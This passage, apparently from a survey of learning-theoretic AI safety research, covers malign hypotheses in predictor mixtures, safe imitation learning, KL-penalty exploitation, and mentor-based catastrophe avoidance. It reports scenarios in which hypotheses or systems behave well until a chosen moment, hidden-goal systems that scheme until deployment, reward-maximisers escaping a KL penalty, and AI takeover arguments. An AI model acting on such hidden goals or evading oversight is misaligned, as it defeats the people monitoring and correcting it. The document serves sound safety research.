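This also limits the number of errors. Suppose the person has one fixed answer to each question, and the mixture gives the wrong answers a combined probability of ε. Its loss on that question is then −ln(1 − ε), which is at least ε. The values of ε therefore add up to at most 6.9, so a system that samples its answers from the mixture will give on average at most about seven wrong answers in total.

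That is a very good record, but it holds only if the predictor sees the person's answer to every question, and it doesn't limit the harm from any one of the seven. A hypothesis that agrees with the truth about a million routine letters keeps its share of the weight, and it can then be wrong about the letter that signs away the company. Unlike the predictor that saved up "points", it only has to match the truth until then.

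### One check a day

When the person checks one random question a day, the 10 bits last much longer. On a bad day, the predictor's expected loss over all 100,000 questions exceeds the good-enough predictor's by at least one bit, so a single random check uses up, on average, at least 1/100,000 of a bit. Using up all 10 bits can therefore take 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years.

Christiano's main concern was an error that nobody corrects because the situation that would reveal it rarely comes up. He knew that a few errors might also be catastrophic, but thought this problem less fundamental and left it for later. In his exotic example, a predictor gives half its weight to the hypothesis that its data come from the ordinary world and half to the hypothesis that they come from a simulation run by someone with their own aims. The simulation hypothesis predicts the person's answers correctly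 except in a few strategically chosen cases, so ordinary data never lower its weight.

If one of each day's 100,000 questions is such a case, checking one question at random each day has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. Detection takes 100,000 days on average, or about 274 years, and there is a 96 percent chance that it takes more than ten years. If the system instead sends the person the question on which the two hypotheses disagree most, it can rule out one of them on the first day. That hypothesis gave the person's actual answer almost no probability, so it loses almost all its weight.

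The same method works with more hypotheses, though more slowly. Each day the person is asked about the question the hypotheses disagree on most. Christiano said that standard techniques limit the bad days to about 1,000 if the predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and at least a thousandth of the weight is on ones as good as the good-enough hypothesis.

Christiano doubted that any strategy could do better in the worst case. Suppose there are 1,024 equally probable hypotheses, one of which is correct, and each gives an unusual answer to a different question. The system gets the correct hypothesis's question wrong every day until the person checks it, and checking any other hypothesis's question rules out only that hypothesis. The class of rules with a single exception, for which KWIK learning needed so many queries, has the same structure. For a predictor that may lose *R* bits and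 a list of *N* questions, he put the minimum at 2^*R* or *N* bad days, whichever is smaller. He would have been very happy with a method that achieved 2^*R*.

### Why disagreement is hard to find

A neural network takes a question and produces one set of probabilities, without keeping a list of hypotheses. Suppose it gives "yes" and "no" 50 percent each on two questions: whether a person's next coin toss will land heads, and whether that person would sign a certain contract. The network may be split on the contract because it contains two incompatible accounts of the person, in which case checking the answer would eliminate one of them. Checking the coin toss would teach the network nothing, even though its output was the same.

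Christiano considered using the predictor to search for questions that it would answer badly. If it finds one, the person's answer corrects it. If such questions exist but it finds none, its forecast of its own errors was wrong and it can learn from that too, although progress may then be exponentially slower. Bad answers are hard to recognize, however, because only the gap between the predictor's loss and the good-enough predictor's loss matters, and both will lose one bit on the coin. Without access to the hypotheses, he saw no clear way to estimate this gap or to choose a question where it was large. None of the standard measures for active learning seemed to work in the worst case.

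To get an answer, he was willing to assume that the predictor was as strong as Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian mixture over all computable hypotheses that gives shorter programs more weight. He was also willing to assume that it could predict its own behaviour, which Solomonoff induction in general cannot do, and that the good-enough predictor had information about which questions the system would answer badly. He also welcomed a proof that the problem is impossible.

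A harder version comes from Christiano's plan for people to delegate parts of a question to copies of the system. To count the 100-bit prime numbers, a person might ask one copy how many begin with 10 and another how many begin with 11. Each copy can divide its question again, so there is a possible question for every string of up to 100 bits, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ in all. Suppose the predictor would give an absurdly large number for the primes that begin with 100100. If it can also predict this error, the error will spread through its predicted answers to the broader questions, up to the original one. The person may then get a wrong total even though nobody asked about 100100. Christiano thought his plan would face a real challenge if this version was impossible to solve.

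### Taylor's scheme for good and bad predictors

Jessica Taylor worked on a simpler case in which the hypotheses are visible. There are *n* predictors. At least one is good, the rest may be "arbitrarily evil", and nobody knows which is which. Searching for questions on which they disagree is risky because a bad predictor can choose where to disagree. It might disagree on a strange question that harms whoever reads it, and the search would then show that question to a person.

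Taylor therefore let the questions come only from the system's ordinary work:

1. A question arrives, and the system must deal with it before it sees the next one.
2. The system compares the predictions of those predictors that have scored well so far.
3. If they disagree significantly, it asks the person, gives the person's answer as its own, and scores every predictor on how well it predicted that answer.
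4. If they agree, it gives the answer they share.

This approach is close to KWIK learning, but it scores predictors instead of eliminating them. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions asked of the person would grow little faster than *n*. A bad predictor can still wait for a particular question to come up, but asking a question that comes up naturally is unlikely to be harmful.

The scheme may need the person's answer when there is no time to ask. Taylor's partial solution was to predict which questions were coming and ask about a disputed one in advance. She wanted the search for disputed questions to be weak, without looking inside the predictors or going through a huge number of possibilities, because a powerful search could again find a question that a bad predictor had designed.

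Christiano objected that the systems he had in mind depend implicitly on answers to a vast number of questions, as in the example of the primes, so he was not sure that asking only naturally arising questions would avoid the problem. Taylor replied that if a question is unsafe to show to a real person, most ways of asking it within the tree are probably unsafe too, and she didn't see why anyone would want to include it. If every question is safe, the system can trace a disagreement at the top downwards. It first checks whether the predictors disagree about what the person at the top would do. If they don't, they must disagree about the answer to one of the smaller questions that this person would ask, so the system moves to that question and repeats the check. In a tree 100 levels deep, this takes at most a few hundred comparisons, rather than 10³⁰.

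Christiano agreed and withdrew the complaint. He still wanted to create troublesome questions before real ones arose, which the scheme does not quite allow. He suggested forcing the artificial questions to resemble real ones, and called the situation tricky. Taylor acknowledged that the original proposal would work with 100,000 questions, since her criticism applied to a much larger number. All of this assumes separate predictors that the system can compare, so Christiano's question about opaque predictors remained open.

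### An imitator that takes the lowest probability

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gave the most complete later answer for visible hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted a guarantee for an imitator that can't restart its task. Earlier proofs, including those of Ross and colleagues, assume that the learner can start again in an identical environment. That assumption fails for a driver whose car won't be replaced after a crash, or a sales representative who can't restart a relationship with a client.

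Their imitator has a list of models of the person it copies, the demonstrator, and gives each a Bayesian weight. It updates the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and decides which to take seriously. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number set by the designers.
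2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any qualifying model gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose three models have weights of 60, 39 and 1 percent, and α is 0.02. The 39 percent model qualifies because its weight is more than 2 percent of 99, the combined weight of the top two models. The 1 percent model drops out because its weight is less than 2 percent of 100, the combined weight of all three. For a routine letter, the heavier remaining model gives "send" 70 percent and "wait" 30 percent, while the other gives 60 and 40. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it sends the letter 60 percent of the time, waits 30 percent of the time and asks the remaining 10 percent.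 For a strange letter, one model gives "send" 100 percent and the other gives "wait" 100 percent. The lower probability is then zero for both actions, so the imitator always asks.

In Christiano's example, the hostile hypothesis and the true one would both qualify. When they flatly disagree about an answer, the imitator asks the person, and the hostile hypothesis loses its weight without having caused a bad answer. The hostile hypothesis cannot make the imitator do anything that another qualifying hypothesis rules out.

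This depends on the true model continuing to qualify. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, it never stops qualifying, where *w* is its starting weight. While it qualifies, the imitator never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never take, so the chance that the imitator ever chooses such an action is at most α/*w*. If the designers set α to a thousandth of *w*, that chance is at most one in a thousand.

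Actions that the demonstrator would take occasionally are harder to handle. If the heavier model in the letters example is correct, the person waits 30 percent of the time. The imitator waits without asking 30 percent of the time and asks 10 percent of the time. When it asks, the person tells it to wait 30 percent of the time, which brings the total to 33 percent. Such small increases can multiply over a long run, so the proof has to show that the imitator asks less and less often.

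It does this by adding up the cubes of the probabilities of asking at each step. With |*A*| possible actions, the expected total is at most

|*A*| α⁻³ (24/*w* + 12).

Because the total is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often, but it may never stop. For example, if the probability of asking at step *t* were 1/√*t*, the cubes of these probabilities would add up to about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and go on asking forever.

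The last theorem shows that any bad event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout stays unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the true model qualifies and the environment treats an action the same way whoever chose it. Earlier guarantees limited the average of a loss with a fixed maximum, and that average barely changes when an event's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred. Cohen and colleagues argued that this rise can matter more than one from 1 to 2 percent, because people go to great lengths to keep the worst events rare. But their limit on the imitator's probability of causing the event falls very slowly as the demonstrator's probability falls. For events that are already extremely unlikely, doubling the number of zeros in the demonstrator's probability reduces the limit only about eightfold.

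Another test of the method used an invented travel agency. Three clients ask for restaurants, and for each client the demonstrator picks four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, with probabilities of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator. A client quits once the recommendations clearly fail to match the right probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client quit, and the imitator asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4 percent of the requests. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to constrain a run of this length or explain why the imitator did well.

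### The cost of a small starting weight

Christiano objected that the bound depends on 1/*w* rather than on its logarithm. The paper acknowledges that errors in full Bayesian prediction tend to grow with the logarithm of 1/*w*, whereas errors of a learner that follows its single most probable model tend to grow with 1/*w*. The new bound resembles the second case but is worse, because α must be smaller than *w* and appears in the bound as α⁻³, so the total grows at least as fast as 1/*w*⁴.

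| Starting weight *w* of the true model | log₂(1/*w*) | 1/*w* | 1/*w*⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 1,024 | about 10¹² |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100 | about 10³⁰ | about 10¹²⁰ |

A model of a person that takes 100 bits to specify belongs in the bottom row, and a realistic model would need far more.

Cohen and colleagues called this dependence disappointing and did not know whether a better rate was possible. They argued informally that watching the demonstrator first would help. If half of the remaining weight at each step is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, the true model's weight nearly doubles each time, and a hundred steps could raise it from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to close to one. They also noted that this fails when each wrong model disagrees with the true one at only one step, and that step is different for every model. Hostile models that predict correctly until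 a chosen moment are of this kind, so watching first helps against ordinary ignorance but not against the problem Christiano had raised.

Some dependence on 1/*w* may be unavoidable, however. In Christiano's question, a predictor that may lose *R* bits corresponds to a true hypothesis with weight 2^−*R*, so the 2^*R* bad days he thought unavoidable equal 1/*w*. The valve controller likewise needed 1,023 questions to avoid every error but could limit itself to ten errors if it never asked. A better proof might remove the fourth power, but it could not make the bound logarithmic in every case without allowing some errors.

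The worst case requires a great many hostile hypotheses, each with at least roughly as much weight as the true one. If there are only a few, the imitator can eliminate them with a few questions. Whether a good predictor would give such hypotheses serious weight is a separate dispute.

### Would a strong imitator be dangerous?

Cohen and Hutter, two of the three researchers behind the 2021 theorem, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the danger is small. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. They think an advanced imitator should not make so basic a mistake, and they want a high degree of rigour from anyone who claims that it would. They then answer six arguments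 to the contrary.

Christiano described one way a hostile predictor could arise. A predictor that considers many possible worlds may consider some that contain intelligent beings. These beings might guess that somebody is using their world to make predictions. They could then broadcast a convincing copy of human behaviour and, at the right moment, insert a "mistake" that serves their interests. The predictor might give this hypothesis considerable weight because "intelligent beings pursuing their interests" is a short description. Christiano thought it possible, but not likely, that this argument was correct.

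Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose which world to imitate. They would pick at random from some collection of important and exploitable worlds, and would need luck to pick ours. But a hypothesis in which the data come from a random world in that collection, with no beings involved, explains the same data, has a shorter description and contains no planned mistake. Any hypothesis also has to specify where in the world the data come from, which adds as much length to the hypothesis with the beings as to any other. Cohen and Hutter add that if the version with the beings were simpler, people should believe it about their own lives.

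If this is right, the honest hypothesis outweighs the hostile one but doesn't eliminate it. If the beings add 20 bits to the description, the hostile hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the simpler, honest one. A system that samples from the mixture would then follow the hostile hypothesis on about one in a million disputed questions. This is reassuring unless another part of the system is searching for those cases.

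David Krueger argues that "achieve X" can be a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule and pursue X by taking over the world. Yudkowsky's objection to act-based agents is similar. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor must account for all of its data, and a model in which people act like people in most contexts but plan optimally in a few special ones is more complicated. No human has ever planned optimally in that sense, so the data contain no examples of it.

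Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how training might produce a system that has a hidden goal but behaves well until it is deployed. Cohen and Hutter apply this idea to an imitator. Part of the network would have to work out what a human would do, while a scheming part approved that output throughout training and planned to stop later. They point out that a component that always approves would do the same job during training, so further training should remove the scheming part or repurpose it. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and depends on how the network is built.

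Their opening argument is weakest in the same place as the mixture bound. The claim that "advanced imitators imitate well" is about overall performance, which a single well-placed error hardly affects. A takeover would be easy to tell from human behaviour, but only once the system had begun to act. The argument also concerns only extinction, so it does not rule out a great deal of lesser damage.

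### When an optimizer exploits the mixture

A hypothesis with a millionth of the weight matters much more if another process is searching for high reward. Developers commonly train a language model to predict human text, then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing too far from the original predictions. The penalty is meant to keep the system from doing things people would not do. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that made Christiano's failing robot look like a good imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this penalty can fail when the original predictor is a Bayesian mixture.

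For any model of the people in the training data and any simple event that has never happened so far, there is another model that behaves identically until the event happens and then acts to maximize reward. The second model's program is longer by Δ bits, which cover descriptions of the event and the reward and a few other short pieces of code. It therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. No amount of data from before the event can distinguish the two models.

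If Δ is 50, the reward-maximizing models have about 10⁻¹⁵ of the weight, so a system that only sampled from the mixture would almost never follow them. But a reinforcement learner may depart from the mixture as long as its total penalty stays within a limit, and switching entirely to the reward-maximizing behaviour adds only about 50 bits to that penalty over its whole life. If the limit is higher than that, the learner can wait for the event and then maximize reward, even if the people it was supposed to stay close to would never do so.

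More training data barely helps. It makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, so Δ grows, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets. They also used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Mixtral, an openly available language model. The original model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the fine-tuned system exploited this, with results they called bad but not catastrophic.

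They propose replacing the mixture with the 2021 imitator, which gives an action zero probability if any sufficiently plausible model does. The reinforcement learner then has no probability of that action to amplify. They summarize the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". The exact method requires far too much computation to run at scale, and at the time they had no approximation good enough to test it.

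## Learning when a single error cannot be undone

A regret bound allows a learner to try everything once. In the earlier example of a lock with 1,024 combinations, the wrong attempts hardly matter if the person then uses the lock a million times. But if one of the wrong combinations sets off an explosive, the bound does not protect the person, who has an even chance of entering that combination before the right one.

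*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses the word "trap" for a state that permanently ruins an agent's prospects. In its example, action *a* earns a reward of 1 every round, while action *b* leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't guarantee low regret in both, because it can find out only by acting.

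Most regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the agent can start again. Others divide time into episodes and measure regret in each one from the state the agent has reached. An agent that has wrecked its car then has no regret, because no action still available to it would do better. Kosoy adds that algorithms with low regret of this kind, if they work for sufficiently general environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. A learner that has to avoid irreversible harm therefore needs information about danger from outside its own experience. Christiano proposed a judge that the learner can consult beforehand, and most of the later theorems use a mentor that it can ask while acting.

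### Rehearsing catastrophes

In Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes*, an agent acts in a series of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. An oracle can judge whether any transcript, real or invented, is catastrophic, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the real world. For a weak system, the oracle might be an analyst who reads transcripts. The agent can't consult the oracle during a real episode, because there is no time for anyone to review each action.

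A single catastrophic transcript in a real episode counts as failure, so Christiano measured an algorithm by two numbers, the probability of failure and the total reward if there is none. He also weakened the usual standard of comparison by requiring the agent to do only as well as the best policy in its class that never makes a catastrophic decision, even if a more reckless policy would earn more. In a batch version of the problem, the agent first goes through many training episodes in which catastrophes carry no penalty, and only its later performance counts.

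If the oracle will answer any number of questions, there is a simple way to "harden" an online learner before each real episode:

1. Run the learner in every possible environment and show the resulting transcripts to the oracle.
2. If one of them is catastrophic, add it to the learner's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If none is catastrophic, begin the real episode.

Suppose the learner is the halving controller for the safety valve, and a transcript is catastrophic if the valve stays open when it should have closed. The controller makes at most ten errors, so the search can find at most ten catastrophic transcripts. These transcripts are hypothetical, so finding them destroys no real tanks. In general, a competent learner stops producing catastrophic transcripts by the time it would have learned the best catastrophe-free policy, so the procedure converges.

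The main difficulty is the search in step 1. If the controller's action depends only on the current reading, the search has to cover 1,024 cases. If it depends on the last ten readings, there are 1,024¹⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰, and each further reading multiplies the number by 1,024. Christiano called this exponential search the big problem with the method and suggested training an adversary to look for failures instead. The oracle is also a problem, because a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. He therefore wanted the oracle to be a team of humans and AI systems more competent than the system in training.

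One reader objected to Christiano's assumption that some policies are safe in every environment. If the oracle considers only what the agent observed, such as a report that the tank has burst, then no policy is safe, because some environment will produce that report whatever the agent does. One solution is to limit what the environment can do, for example by excluding tanks that burst at normal pressure. The other is to have the oracle also consider the agent's actions, so that a transcript is catastrophic only if the agent did something that could be expected to turn out badly.

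Christiano's description of the oracle is closer to the second. He wanted it to mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and the agent's observations were plausible enough that people had a right to expect it to cope. The guarantee then covers only the agent's decisions, so the tank may still burst for other reasons. The reader thought this amounted to training a system to be robustly corrigible, meaning that it reliably accepts human correction, which is a different aim from preventing every catastrophe.

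### Testing where danger is likely

The search can be much shorter if someone can guess roughly where the dangers are. In *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea of Taylor's, Taylor and Carey worked out how much a guess helps. The learner has to choose one of *K* "arms", which could be ready-made controllers. It first tests them in an exploration phase and sees the results, including catastrophic ones. These do no harm because the tests are simulations or because people only evaluate what the controller would have done. The learner then picks one arm for real use.

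If arm *i* handles input *x*, its payoff is

*M*(*x*, *i*) = *R*(*x*, *i*) − *C*(*x*, *i*)/τ,

where *R* is the reward, at most *b*, and *C* is the risk of catastrophe. The risk tolerance τ sets the price of a catastrophe. With τ = 0.0001, a certain catastrophe costs 10,000 units of reward. The learner should end up, with probability at least 1 − δ, with an arm whose average payoff is within ε of the best.

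The standard approach draws test inputs from the distribution *p* that the arm will meet in use. The number of tests it needs is proportional to

*K*(*b* + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε².

The term in brackets is the range of possible payoffs. For *b* = 1 and τ = 0.0001, its square is about 100,000,000. With ten arms, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the whole expression is about 460 billion. The number is large because a danger that arises once in 100,000 inputs will rarely show up in testing, and it changes the average a lot when it does.

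Taylor and Carey's alternative also uses a risk distribution *qᵢ* for each arm, which describes the inputs on which that arm causes its catastrophes. The learner doesn't know *qᵢ*, but it has a guess *q̂ᵢ* with a grain of truth: *q̂ᵢ*(*x*) ≥ *qᵢ*(*x*)/*a* for every *x*, where *a* is a known constant. If *a* is 10, the guess gives each dangerous input at least a tenth of the weight it should have. In each test, the learner draws one input *x* from *p* to measure the reward and another, *x*′, from *q̂ᵢ* to measure the risk. It then calculates a surrogate payoff:

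*R*(*x*, *i*) − min(*a*(*b* + ε), *p*(*x*′)*C*(*x*′, *i*)/(*q̂ᵢ*(*x*′)τ)).

Dividing *p* by *q̂ᵢ* is importance weighting again, and the cap *a*(*b* + ε) keeps the payoff's range small. With *a* = 10, *b* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the cap is 11, so the payoff lies between −11 and 1.

Suppose an arm always causes a catastrophe, with a penalty of 10,000, on a type of input that makes up one in 100,000 of the total, and is otherwise safe. Its true average penalty is 10,000/100,000 = 0.1. If the guess gives this type of input a probability of 10 percent, each test on it yields a penalty of 0.00001/(0.1 × 0.0001) = 1. One test in ten uses this type of input, so the average penalty across tests is 0.1, which equals the true average.

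If the dangerous input is a hundred times as common, the true penalty is 10, and each test on that input would yield a penalty of 100, which the cap reduces to 11. The average penalty is then 1.1, far below the true figure, but the arm earns at most 1 in reward, so it scores at most −0.1. A risk-free arm scores at least 0, so the dangerous arm is at least ε behind and the learner won't choose it. The theorem in *Online Learning 2* shows that whenever an arm's surrogate payoff is less than ε below the best, the cap has not distorted it, so it equals the arm's real payoff.

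The number of tests is now proportional to

*K*(*b* + *a*(*b* + ε))² ln(1/δ)/ε²,

which no longer contains τ. The squared range is (1 + 11)² = 144, and the whole expression falls from about 460 billion to about 660,000.

The post gives the improvement as a factor of *a*(ε + *b*)/(*b* + 1/τ), which does not match its own bounds. For these values the fraction is 11/10,001, or about 0.001. A speed-up factor should be greater than 1, so the fraction is upside down, and its reciprocal is about 900. But the bounds depend on the squares of the ranges, so their ratio is (10,001/12)², or about 695,000, which makes the method much better than the post claims.

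Christiano commented that the result resembled repeatedly testing an arm to check that it is not catastrophic. With *a* = 10, an arm that causes certain catastrophes on some inputs has at least a one-in-ten chance of causing one in each test drawn from the guess, so 44 tests without a catastrophe would rule out such an arm with 99 percent confidence. Taylor agreed that the two are equivalent when no risk is tolerable, but the post's method also allows a trade-off between risk and reward. She thought that the square in the bound was almost certainly unnecessary, and that the main point was for the bound to depend on *a* rather than on 1/τ.

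The size of τ matters because the chosen arm can still have a catastrophe risk of up to (*b* + ε)τ per input. In the example, this limit is 0.00011, which allows up to a 67 percent chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 inputs. Taylor and Carey had in mind much smaller tolerances, around 10⁻²⁰. At that level, standard testing would be infeasible, while the surrogate method would need no more tests than before.

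These savings depend on the guess. If it leaves out one kind of danger, no finite *a* satisfies the grain-of-truth condition and the theorem does not apply. *Online Learning 2* acknowledges that it may be very hard to find a guess that works for every arm and every input. The learner also has to know *p*, at least one arm has to be free of risk, and exploration has to be harmless. The last condition fails if the system can escape from the simulation used to test it.

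The sequel, *Online Learning 3*, removes the separate exploration phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks at every step. The learner picks an arm and then, with some probability, makes the step a test, in which it sees the reward and the risk but earns nothing. Otherwise it earns the payoff without seeing it. The learner receives an estimate of how often to test each choice. These estimates must never be too low, and their total may exceed the ideal by at most a constant factor. When the risk is high enough, the estimate is 1, so the learner always tests and the dangerous action never takes effect.

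Over *T* steps, the regret and the number of tests are both of order *T*^(5/6), regardless of τ. For a million steps that is 100,000, ignoring other factors. Taylor and Carey called the bound very loose and hoped to get closer to *T*^(2/3), or 10,000. They also pointed out that the assumption of a risk-free option suits systems that can stay still, which a self-driving car in traffic can't safely do. The theorem shows how to use warnings efficiently, but someone has to supply them, which Taylor and Carey expected to require a lot of data, perhaps labelled by people or with the help of simulations.

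### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaced the advance warnings with a mentor. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that there has been none so far. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

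This objective requires much more than an ordinary regret bound. A learner that makes 1,000 errors in a million rounds has an excellent record by the usual standard, but if each error carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore wanted total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds *T* grows. They also wanted the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero.

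They assumed that knowledge transfers between similar inputs, which they call local generalization. If the agent does at input *x* what the mentor would do at input *x*′, rather than what the mentor would do at *x*, this lowers its payoff by at most *L* times the distance between the two inputs. For example, advice about a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for one of 3.1 millimetres. The agent can learn only from the mentor. It never sees its payoffs, since in reality people observe only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was.

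Even with this assumption, the goal is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, then, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor never would. This is true even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

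The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own correct action. Knowing the right action in one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions, with *L* = 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. A wrong action has a 0.00005 chance of causing a catastrophe in the middle of a section, and half that on average. Over 450,000 wrong actions, the agent's chance of survival is about one in 77,000.

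The mentor's policy in this example is too irregular to learn. The positive result assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that this class is learnable in the ordinary sense. One version requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension and allows an adversary to choose every input. The other requires only a finite VC dimension, which measures how hard a class is to learn from batches of i.i.d. data, but the adversary must choose a distribution that isn't too concentrated, and the input is drawn from it at random. This second version covers the valve with a continuous gauge, which the first excludes.

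The algorithm combines two methods. The first is Hedge, a relative of the weighted majority algorithm, which keeps weights on the policies and proposes an action. It queries the mentor in randomly chosen rounds to keep the weights up to date. The second is a similarity check. Before acting on a proposal, the agent queries the mentor unless the mentor has already recommended the same action for a sufficiently similar input.

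Hedge limits the number of errors, and the distance check limits how much each one adds to the chance of catastrophe. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 errors that each add at most 0.0001, so the total is at most about 0.01. If the designers plan for a billion rounds, they set a stricter distance threshold from the start. The agent then makes about 1,000 errors that each add at most 0.000001, and the limit on the total falls to about 0.001.

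For inputs with *n* dimensions, the total regret is of order *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) and the number of questions of order *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). For a million rounds, again without constants and logarithms, these come to:

| Dimensions *n* | Added chance of catastrophe | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | about 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | about 720,000 |

With ten dimensions, reducing the added chance to 0.01 would take 10⁴² rounds. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, so the theorem is useful only if a few numbers can describe what matters about a situation.

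The guarantee also depends heavily on local generalization, which allows the agent to make errors because errors on familiar inputs are nearly harmless. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to make no errors at all, which is close to what MIRI had asked for. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can't do this without constantly asking the mentor questions, even with a finite VC dimension and an adversary that can't choose inputs precisely.

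### Earning reward without a second chance

A system can avoid catastrophe and still be useless. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent. The paper compares the total reward of the agent with that of the mentor when both start in the same place and then act independently. If the mentor takes an action that leads to permanent high reward and the agent falls into a trap, the comparison counts the reward the agent misses at every later step.

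They proved that the earlier algorithm achieves this without any change. Suppose its total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most *r*, however the payoffs are defined. The payoffs can represent the chance of staying on course for any set of good states, so at each step the agent's chance of being in those states is at most *r* below the mentor's. Rewards are at most 1, so ending up in worse states reduces total reward by at most *rT* over *T* steps. Choosing worse actions in the states it reaches reduces it by at most another *r*. The total loss is therefore at most (*T* + 1)*r*, which grows more slowly than *T* if *r* approaches zero.

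With slightly different settings from the earlier paper, both the regret and the number of questions are of order *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). For a million steps, that is about 32,000 in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten. Plaut and colleagues say that these rates are barely sublinear when *n* is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that data collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

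This agent learns only from its mentor and never sees a reward, so the theorem promises no more than about the mentor's own performance. Kosoy's agent can do much better than its mentor, whom she calls an advisor, but only in a simpler world. It has a finite list of *N* hypotheses, each covering both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves, and the environment has a finite number of states and actions. The agent proceeds as follows:

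1. It draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and works out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
2. For a fixed number of steps, it considers the action that this policy recommends. It takes the action only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the mentor would sometimes take it too. Otherwise it lets the mentor act.
3. It updates its beliefs after each step and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. At the end of the period it draws again.

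The mentor never enters a trap under any of the hypotheses, so an action that the mentor would sometimes take is safe. This is close to the 2021 imitator's rule of never taking an action that a qualifying model rules out, and it has the same weakness, which is that the agent might discard the true hypothesis. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the chance that it does is at most η*N*, which corresponds to the α/*w* limit for the imitator.

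Kosoy measures time by an effective horizon, which is how far ahead the agent looks, given how it discounts future rewards. The regret grows with the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of times the mentor has to act grows with the horizon's fourth root. Considering only these powers, a horizon of 100 million steps gives a regret of a million and 100 interventions. But the regret bound for any particular environment also contains a factor of *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With 1,024 hypotheses, the horizon has to exceed 2⁶⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁸, before the bound is informative.

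*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) drops the restriction to finite environments and uses a Bayesian mixture that can cover any computable environment. Real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. If *L* = 1,000 and the agent gives a scheme a 1 percent chance of earning −1,000 and a 99 percent chance of earning 1, the scheme's expected reward is about −9.

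The agent normally maximizes its expected reward. If even its best option has an expected value of −1 or lower, it hands control to a mentor. It also hands over at random, with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, so that it can learn from strategies it would not have tried. These random handovers slowly get longer, and they take up a large share of the early run. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mentors would be in control about 70 percent of the time around the millionth step, and about 4 percent around the trillionth.

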